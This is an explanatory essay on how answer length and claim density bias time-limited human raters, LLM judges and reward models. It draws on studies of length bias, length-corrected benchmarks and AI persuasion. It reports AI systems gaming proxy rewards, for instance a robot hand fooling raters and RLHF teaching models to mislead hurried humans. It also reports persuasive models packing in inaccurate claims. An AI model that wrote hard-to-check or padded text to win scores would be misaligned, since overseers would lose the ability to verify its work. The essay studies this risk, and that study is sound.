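# How answer length and density separate the judgments of time-limited human raters from those of model judges

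## How people and models grade an answer

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The companies that build these models grade the text to find out which model is better and to train the next one. People do some of this grading, and other language models do the rest. Anything they grade, such as an answer, a proof, a summary or a computer program, is called an *artifact*.

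### The tasks and the people

Most grading takes one of two forms. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees a question and two answers side by side and picks the better answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a typical version, with five options running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". In the other form, the rater sees a single answer and judges whether it is correct or gives it a mark out of ten. Sometimes the rater also gets a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn or lose points, and the points add up to one score.

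Comparing two answers is quicker than marking them against a rubric. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had practising attorneys judge the same kind of legal work both ways. A comparison took them a median of 1.92 minutes and a rubric 4.73. The comparisons also recovered the order of quality that the researchers had built into the documents much more accurately, with a mean rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15 for the rubrics. However, a comparison cannot establish that an answer is right, because one answer wins even when both are wrong.

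The raters are mostly contractors. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that hundreds of them review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies. Anthropic told him that it also uses human review. According to an internal document Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them were fired for using a chatbot to do the work, so a rating attributed to a human is occasionally a model's.

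The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), with the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers, whose median wage was $15 an hour. Of these, 69% had to meet target times per task, and more than half of that group said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. One former worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A union's survey of 160 people is thin evidence about a workforce of many thousands, but its results fit an earlier report. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites Bloomberg's finding that raters of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes per task.

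Raters in research studies can be quick as well. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, by He, Qi and colleagues (2026), trained annotators took a median of 47 to 48 seconds to choose between two replies in a conversation. Harder material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds on average for deliberately difficult questions with two long answers each. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation took over an hour per comparison. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts that review at 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes to do the task from scratch.

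A *time-limited rater* is a person who judges an answer under a set deadline or in the few minutes they choose to spend on it. We can identify such a rater's mistakes by comparing their judgment with the *untimed reference*, which is the verdict of careful evaluators who have no deadline, or the result of an objective test, such as running a program on inputs with known outputs. The untimed reference is a better standard than the hurried rating, but it is imperfect, because *Counting the Bandages* notes that any finite review misses something.

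### Model judges

A *model judge* is any language model that scores text. Often it is an ordinary chatbot model with grading instructions in its prompt, usually called an *LLM judge* (LLM stands for large language model). The instructions in one such prompt, which *WorkFactory* (2026) reproduces, begin with "Determine which blinded submission better fulfills the original professional task". They list criteria including correctness, completeness and usability, and forbid favouring a submission because it came first or second. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to the order of the answers among the well-documented biases of LLM judges, along with generosity and a preference for longer answers.

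Developers put up with the biases because model judges are cheap and fast. Model judges are also not obviously worse than a second human grader. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

A *reward model* is a language model that has learned to output a number for any answer it receives. The standard recipe starts from human comparisons. Write r(A) for the number that the reward model assigns to answer A. The recipe treats the chance that a person prefers A to B as

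P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made. It doesn't take into account why people made those choices, so the reward model may learn to favor answers for being right or for looking thorough, depending on what led people to pick them.

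### From a score to a training signal

Once an automatic score exists, developers can train against it without asking a person about each new answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the last step, called *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The score can instead come from an LLM judge or a rubric total.

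A simpler method is to draw several answers to the same question, score them and keep the best one. The developer can show that answer to the user, or collect many such answers and train on them. Either way, selection favours any trait that correlates with a high score. Suppose that scores and lengths both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3, a modest figure chosen for illustration. The best-scoring of 16 answers will average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in score, and therefore about half a standard deviation above the mean in length, even if no one wanted longer answers.

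The score used in training is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correctness as experts without a time limit would determine it, the rating given by a person short of time, and the automatic score that imitates this rating. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the three-step procedure above.) An answer can get a higher automatic score without being more correct.

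### Length, density and checkability

Length is easy to measure by counting words. The *length effect* is the change in a rater's verdict when an answer grows longer while its correctness and relevant content stay fixed. For example, an answer might gain a point by repeating its conclusion in other words. If a longer answer wins because it covers a case that the shorter one left out, the rater has rewarded content, which is not a bias.

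*Claim density* is the number of separately checkable claims per word, or per minute of reading. "The bridge opened in 1932" has five words and one claim. "The steel bridge opened in May 1932, two years late" has ten words and four claims, counting the month and the year separately, so its density is twice as high. Two people may divide the same sentence into different numbers of claims, and so measure different densities.

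*Checkability* is how reliably a given reader, in a given amount of time, accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. The definition includes both because a rater who approves everything accepts every correct answer but also every incorrect one. Judging an incorrect answer to be correct is called a *false acceptance*. Checkability depends on both the text and the reader. A first-year student may be unable to check a proof in a week that a professor can check in ten minutes.

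It is easy to run checkability together with three neighbouring qualities.

- Readability is how easily the text goes in. "The village had 312 inhabitants in 1740" is as readable as a sentence gets, and a rater without the parish records has no way to check it.
- Persuasiveness raises approval whether or not the answer is right. A wrong dose of a medicine, stated firmly and backed by an invented study, is persuasive, and it makes the reader's verdict worse.
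- Correctness concerns the artifact alone. "17 × 23 = 381" is incorrect and highly checkable, since a minute with a pencil gives 391.

The last basic term is *divergence*, a systematic difference between the verdicts of people and model judges on the same texts. Disagreement alone does not establish divergence, because the same person may judge the same pair of answers differently on another day. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. If a model judge disagrees with a person a third of the time, the disagreement may therefore be only noise.

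Maia Polo and colleagues model the judge's underlying score as the human score times a constant, plus a contribution from features of the text such as its length. If the contribution from length is zero, people and the judge treat length alike, though both may like it far too much. In that case, the researchers warn, removing the preference for length from the judge alone could push its verdicts further from people's.

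### The reading budget

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at 238 words a minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. Rounded to 240, the average is four words a second. A rater's *reading budget*, the number of words they can read before the deadline, is this rate multiplied by the time available.

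Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to grade each solution in a study of mathematical answers. Wen and colleagues allowed 3 minutes for an answer about a long passage and 10 minutes for a program.

| Time | Words at 240 a minute | Range for most adults | At the speed of harder error-spotting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 180 | 130–225 | 100–160 |
| 3 minutes | 720 | 525–900 | 390–640 |
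| 10 minutes | 2,400 | 1,750–3,000 | 1,300–2,100 |

A rater comparing two answers in 45 seconds has time to read 90 words of each, and fewer if they also read the question. The attorneys' median of 1.92 minutes is enough time to read about 460 words. Reading two 1,000-word memos would take more than eight minutes.

The final column is included because checking is slower than reading. Brysbaert reviews old reading tests in which students had to mark a word that spoiled the sense of a paragraph. They averaged about 310 words a minute with easy texts, but between 130 and 212 on two tests with college-level texts. The harder tests also ran longer, so the need to spot errors cannot explain the whole drop. But a misplaced word is about the easiest error to find, since it requires no arithmetic or search. A rater who confirms a date or reruns a calculation will go slower still.

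A little algebra shows how length and density use up the budget. Let a rater have T seconds for an answer of L words with d claims per word, and let the rater first read it through at v words a second. The time left for each claim is

(T − L/v) / (d × L).

A rater who has three minutes and reads four words a second needs 150 seconds to read a 600-word answer. That leaves 2 seconds to check each claim if the answer makes 15 claims, and 1 second if it makes 30. If the same 15 claims are put into 300 words, the rater has 7 seconds for each, even though the density has doubled. A 720-word answer takes the full three minutes to read, which leaves no time for checking, and the rater can't finish a longer one. These figures are rough, because real raters skim, skip and concentrate on what looks suspicious, and dense prose probably slows reading. Still, a shorter answer can be denser and easier to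 check, provided that the number of claims stays the same.

Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people trained by rating flat images of it. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because from that angle the raters could not tell this from a grasp. Casper and colleagues add that limited time or attention can mislead raters in the same way, even when all the information is in front of them. For example, a rater who stops reading an answer at the sixth paragraph will miss an error in the ninth.

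### The argument in four premises

A model judge has no such deadline. It can take in a 5,000-word answer in seconds, and its score carries no automatic deduction for text that would exhaust a person's budget. Hence an argument about where training leads:

1. Longer or denser answers win higher scores from people and from models.
2. People short of time miss more errors in such answers.
3. Model judges do not share that limit in the same way.
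4. Training on model scores therefore moves text toward forms people cannot check.

The conclusion depends on all three claims before it. Premise 1 must describe an effect of length or density with content held fixed, because otherwise training may just be making answers more complete. Premise 2 is needed to show that long answers are dangerous and not just tedious, because if people caught errors equally well at any length, extra words would only take longer to read.

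Premise 3 is ambiguous because "not in the same way" covers two different situations. Model judges might catch the errors that people miss in long answers. Training would then tend to produce text that is correct but that people have to take on trust. Or model judges might read every word and still miss errors for reasons unrelated to time limits, so false claims could pass both kinds of grader.

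Premise 4 is also a prediction about what trained models write, and experiments can test it directly. It could be false even if the other premises hold, for instance because developers penalize length or reward answers that a hurried person can verify.

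## Length: when a longer answer earns a higher score

Longer answers tend to score higher. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 public preference datasets and found that the winning answers were generally longer than the losing ones. They also gave ten reward models concise, ordinary and detailed versions of GPT-4's answers to the same questions. All ten gave the detailed versions the highest average score and the concise versions the lowest. These results don't establish the first premise, because three things can make length and score rise together.

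A longer answer deserves a higher score when the extra length adds useful content. A rater who rewards padding shows a bias called the length effect.

The remaining possibility is that raters treat length itself as a sign of quality. Someone who sees a full page may assume that it took effort and knowledge to write, and score it higher before weighing what it says. This habit is one reason padding can raise a score. It is a bias even when the extra text is good, because the rater would have given the same credit to bad text. *Promises and lies*, a study of deception in written messages, describes how people learn to treat long messages as strong if strong arguments usually come in long messages. This rule made some sense when longer messages took more time to write, but a language model can produce 500 words almost as easily as 50.

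### More confidence, but no better judgment

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation for every question, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions and others saw trivia questions. The models had answered between 50% and 63% of the questions correctly.

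In the main experiment, 179 of the participants saw nine types of explanation, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model that wrote them, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest type had about nine words and gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

Longer explanations made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. The factor was 25 for long explanations against short ones, and above 100 for short ones against the bare statements. Both are strong evidence that the effect exists, though a Bayes factor doesn't measure its size.

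The longer explanations raised participants' confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant would give a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, where guessing would score 0.5. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means that the data fit "no difference" about four times better than a difference. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same sets of questions. These probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, which the longer explanations did not convey.

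Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue. But most participants also lacked the knowledge to evaluate the reasoning, so more of it was little help to them. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on those same questions. Time was probably not the main obstacle, since even 115 words take only half a minute to read. Longer explanations can therefore raise confidence even when people have time to read them in full.

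The long explanations contained more reasoning than the short ones, so this was not a test of padding alone. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) comes closer. It used ten reviews of ten scientific papers and a "uselessly elongated" version of each, with more words but the same content. People at the conference scored the reviews for quality in a randomised trial. According to Steyvers and colleagues, the longer versions seemed more persuasive and informative. Ten reviews are a narrow sample of writing, but the design rules out extra useful content as the explanation.

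The effect of a longer answer can depend on what the added text contains. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with a model's answers, and varied whether the answers came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions both help readers check an answer, while more fluent reasoning may not.

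### Model judges since 2023

Some early LLM judges favored padded answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A list of five items became a list of ten that covered the same five points. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

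Reward models had a similar weakness. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models with the standard human-feedback recipe and asked how much of the rise in reward came from length. They sorted answers into narrow bands of similar length and compared the scores before and after training within each band, where gains could not come from writing more. These gains made up 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT (a set of questions with human preference labels), 27% on a set of artificial dialogues, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

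Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. Models trained this way beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while models given ordinary training won 58%, 58% and 63%. These similar results suggest that ordinary training taught the models almost nothing except length, but LLM judges decided the comparisons and may have favoured length themselves. The longest of eight answers from the starting model also won only 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons, even though on WebGPT those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Training for length had therefore changed more than the word count. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so answers grew longer by becoming more descriptive.

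Newer model judges no longer all respond to length in the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should lead an unbiased judge to call a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which is weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 favours brevity but much better evidence that it doesn't favour padding.

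Soumik also cut 25 answers short and paired each with the complete original. Each of the five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 therefore rewarded length only when it added content. In the same tests, formatting affected most judges more than padding did. Four of the five strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to plain prose with identical content.

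Some reward models no longer favor longer answers and instead penalize them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem they prepared a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (averages of 171 and 184 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or wordy. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct solution when it was wordy, which shows that it was responding to length. Several newer models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, were more likely to choose the incorrect solution when the correct one was wordy.

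The developers of these newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. So the first premise is false for several of the best recent reward models when the extra words add nothing.

### Words or information

Hu and colleagues propose that model judges mostly reward information, and reward length because longer answers usually hold more of it. They split the quality that a judge assigns to an answer into two parts:

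quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer one could not predict from the question.

The researchers tested the idea on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions. GPT-4 wrote the answers and also judged them against its own ordinary answers, so an unchanged answer has a *win rate* (share of comparisons won) of 50%. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Asking GPT-4 for detailed answers raised the win rate to 66%, and asking for concise ones lowered it to 16%.

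More information helped only up to a point. Answers that averaged 146 words won 21% of comparisons, and the win rate rose to 71% at an average of 708 words. It fell to 67% at 913 words, although the measured information was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, for instance because very long answers become less consistent. That is plausible, but they infer the lower desirability from the win rate it is meant to explain.

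A greater difficulty is that entropy does not measure truth. An invented date is as unpredictable as a real one and adds as much information mass. In the formula, an invented date should lower the answer's desirability, but it only does so if the judge detects the error. A judge that rewards information and misses errors will score an answer higher if it has ten additional false details.

### Who would win at equal length?

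Benchmark designers have tried to remove the effect of length from the score after the fact. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing how much length can affect the score. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

They therefore ask what the win rate would be if the two answers had the same length. The calculation has three steps.

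1. Collect the judge's verdict on every instruction, together with the lengths of the model's answer and of the answer it competes against, called the baseline.
2. Fit a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the chance of winning:

   P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + φ × tanh(D) + i))

Here m is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, i adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction, and D is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function bounds the length term, so each further increase in length matters less. The strength of the length effect is φ, which comes out positive if the model wins more often on instructions where its answer is longer. The third step is to set the length term to zero, recalculate the chance of winning for each instruction, and take the average.

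Suppose an invented model has m = −0.4 and φ = 0.8, and the instruction is of average difficulty (i = 0). The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than usual relative to the baseline, so D = 1 and tanh(D) = 0.76. The sum is −0.4 + 0.61 = 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%. The regression therefore attributes the model's slight apparent lead over the baseline to length.

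With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 scored 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer than before. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction can still be manipulated. A developer could cut nearly every answer to a few characters and leave intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length, so that the regression attributes the losses to short length. This trick raised one score from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a safeguard that holds φ near zero brought it down only to 12.2%. Even without such tricks, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29% by asking for different lengths.

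The main objection is that the correction also removes credit for useful detail. A model that covers more cases writes longer answers, and it wins on the instructions where those extra cases matter. The regression can't separate these wins from wins by padding, so it assigns both to φ, and the third step removes both. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the goal is to compare the models as if their answers had equal length.

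Hu and colleagues gathered evidence for the objection by having 25 people who work on language models judge the same answers. The table gives win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | People | Model judge, raw | Model judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

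The raw scores are within about five points of the human ones in every row, while the length-controlled scores are off by 7 to 24 points. In the last row, the correction erases an advantage that people saw clearly. But they may have rewarded length out of habit, as the participants in the Steyvers study seem to have done. Preference votes can't establish whether the extra detail deserved the higher scores, which would require an untimed reference.

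Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In that test, people chose the detailed answers 56.0% of the time, compared with 61.6% against the ordinary answers, so matching the lengths removed about half of the lead over an even split. The model judge's figures were within about a percentage point of the human ones.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments by Bu and colleagues in which two methods for removing the effect of length from reward models weakened the link between length and reward but also made the models less accurate overall. On prompts where human annotators favoured the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

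### Longer answers contain more errors

Rewarding extra detail would do little harm if the detail were always true. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how often it is true. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each response into individual facts and searched for support in Wikipedia, then in Google results. On a sample of 786 facts, its verdicts matched those of the majority of three human checkers 89% of the time.

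*Factual precision*, the share of facts that are supported, fell as the responses got longer. In the biographies it fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500, and in the descriptions from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker's error rate is larger than these declines, but errors that occur equally often at every length would not produce a steady trend.

The researchers tested three explanations. The first was that early mistakes lead to later ones. They planted a false birth date in the opening sentence, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as without it (91.2% against 90.8%). The second was that the model becomes less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. They had GPT-4o write a section on each person's career after an opening section of varying length, and the career section was about 92.5% accurate at every length.

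The remaining explanation, called *facts exhaustion*, is that the model uses its more reliable knowledge first and fills the rest of the space with less reliable details. If so, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 200 words on each of two topics, and they did. For the topics of early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic had its own 400 words and 88.3% when the two shared 400 words. The gaps for the other pairs of topics were similar. All the experiments used GPT-4o, so models with more knowledge may run out of reliable facts later.

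A fall of four percentage points can add many errors because a longer response also contains more facts. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has five times as many facts as a 100-word one, and 9.5% of them lack support instead of 5.5%. The longer biography then has almost nine times as many unsupported facts. It is also more informative, with nearly five times as many supported ones. A rater may be right to reward it for the extra information, but has far more errors to find.

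### Metrics that prefer shorter translations

Model judges can also penalise length. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four automatic metrics that developers of machine translation use to score a translation when they have no human version to compare it with. The researchers applied the metrics to professional translations from English into ten languages. They scored the first one or two sentences of a document, then added the following passages one at a time. They treated the translations as free of errors, so the score should have held steady. With five passages, it had fallen by between 1.5 and 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the metric and the language. The researchers argue that these drops are too large to be explained by longer texts having more room for tiny flaws.

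They also compared pairs of translations of the same text that two bilingual raters considered equally good. On these pairs, they tested two metrics trained on human error annotations. Averaged over the languages, these metrics gave the shorter translation the better score between 50.4% and 60.4% of the time, so the bias ranged from almost none to moderate.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. Long passages without errors are rare there, because more text offers more chances to make one, so a metric trained on this data learns to associate length with error. Larger models did not reliably do better. Training on errors relative to length, instead of total errors, substantially reduced the bias.

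Both this study and Soumik's tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. It favoured padded text when choosing the better of two answers, but when scoring translations it lowered its scores as correct text grew longer. The most likely reason is that extra text can look like extra help in a comparison, whereas a judge that lists errors and adds up penalties can only take points away. Whether a model judge rewards length therefore depends on both the model and the task its developers give it.

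## Density: how many claims a reader must weigh at once

Two answers of the same length can contain very different numbers of claims for a reader to check. The table contains four descriptions of an invented lighthouse, each 20 or 40 words long, with 15 or 30 claims per 100 words.

| Version | Text | Words | Claims | Claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, sparse | The lighthouse has walls of granite. It opened in the year 1871 and rises to a height of 30 metres. | 20 | 3 | 15 |
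| Short, dense | The granite lighthouse, designed by Ada Holm, opened in 1871, rises 30 metres, cost £9,000 and flashes every ten seconds. | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Long, sparse | The lighthouse has walls of granite, and the person who designed it was Ada Holm. It opened in the year 1871. It rises to a height of 30 metres. It cost £9,000, and its light flashes once every ten seconds. | 40 | 6 | 15 |
| Long, dense | The granite lighthouse, designed by Ada Holm, opened in 1871, rises 30 metres, cost £9,000 and flashes every ten seconds. It has 140 steps, nine windows, two keepers, a red door, a copper roof and a range of 25 kilometres. | 40 | 12 | 30 |

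The short dense version and the long sparse version make the same six claims, so a reader has the same facts to check. Density changes how quickly a reader encounters those claims, which matters if they need a moment to doubt each one.

Researchers use "density" for several different quantities. Some of the best-known results are about the total number of claims and give little information about the number per word.

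### More claims, more persuasion

The largest experiments on how people respond to many claims come from research on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models, most of which were told to change the participants' minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

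Each model received one of eight strategies at random, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Supplying facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also produced the most fact-checkable claims. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change. The researchers call the number of claims per conversation "information density", but a model could raise that number simply by writing more.

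The estimated correlation of 0.76 is based on only eight strategies, and its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. A separate part of the study makes the link more credible. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion, without instructing it to favour claims. At each turn they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and added about 1.2 claims per conversation.

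Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) used the facts strategy, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 14 and 10 percentage points in two separate studies. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

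The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A simpler explanation is that a model runs short of true claims when it has to produce many, as GPT-4o seems to have done in the long biographies that Zhao and colleagues requested.

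### Holding AI to human length and speed

In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional persuaders and competitive debaters, analysing 18,978 conversations from four experiments. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. The AI systems averaged 294 words, replied almost at once, and moved opinions 6.0 points further.

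Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that let them question the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. The AI's lead was now 4.1 points, although the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the same experiment, the researchers also limited some of the AI systems to human length and speed, with replies of about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. These systems' lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

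The number of claims fell along with the number of words. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

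Hackenburg and colleagues call their explanation a "claim-density" account, by which they again mean claims per conversation. Dividing their averages by the number of words gives a different result.

| | Unrestricted AI | AI at human length and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 55 |
| Replies per conversation | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Claims per conversation | about 37 | about 12 |
| Claims per reply | 5.7 | 1.9 |
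| Claims per 100 words | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The restricted AI made more claims per word and was less persuasive, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that dense prose is more persuasive. The restriction reduced the total number of claims and the number that arrived together. The unrestricted AI gave participants nearly six claims at once, while the restricted one gave them about two every minute and a half.

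Length and speed changed together, so the AI could have lost its advantage for several reasons. Participants may have been less impressed by replies that were shorter or made fewer claims, or they may have used the pauses to think of objections. When the researchers put the numbers of claims and words into one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion, which counts against an effect of length alone.

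The researchers also tested the idea about pauses indirectly. Opinions that people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if long, fast replies worked by preventing scrutiny, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect. Five to ten months later, its effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An experiment that varied length and delay separately would be a much better test.

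### From persuasion to grading

The people in these experiments reported their own views on policy questions, most of which have no correct answer, whereas a rater has to decide whether an answer is right. Participants could also reply and ask questions, while a rater usually reads a finished text. This second difference affects the size of the results, since in the 2025 experiments conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model.

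The effect of information also depends on what researchers measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the techniques.

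Grading is more like stating an opinion than signing a petition, so the petition result is weak evidence that raters will ignore extra claims. The finding most likely to apply to grading is that participants gave false claims about as much weight as true ones, since a rater who cannot check a claim is in the same position. But participants in these studies had no answer key and no reason to look for errors, and either could make people more careful.

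### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

Some model judges also reward false claims. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied how vision-language models, which process images and text, judge answers to questions about pictures. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly explained that the name was not visible. The other invented a name and falsely said it was inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the second answer, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the picture did not show the name.

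They call this *informativeness bias*. An informative answer, in their sense, goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To measure the bias, they took pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o then marked which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the picture, and its choices matched those of human annotators in over 90% of a sample. The bias is the difference between two accuracies:

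informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one − accuracy when the better answer is the less informative one

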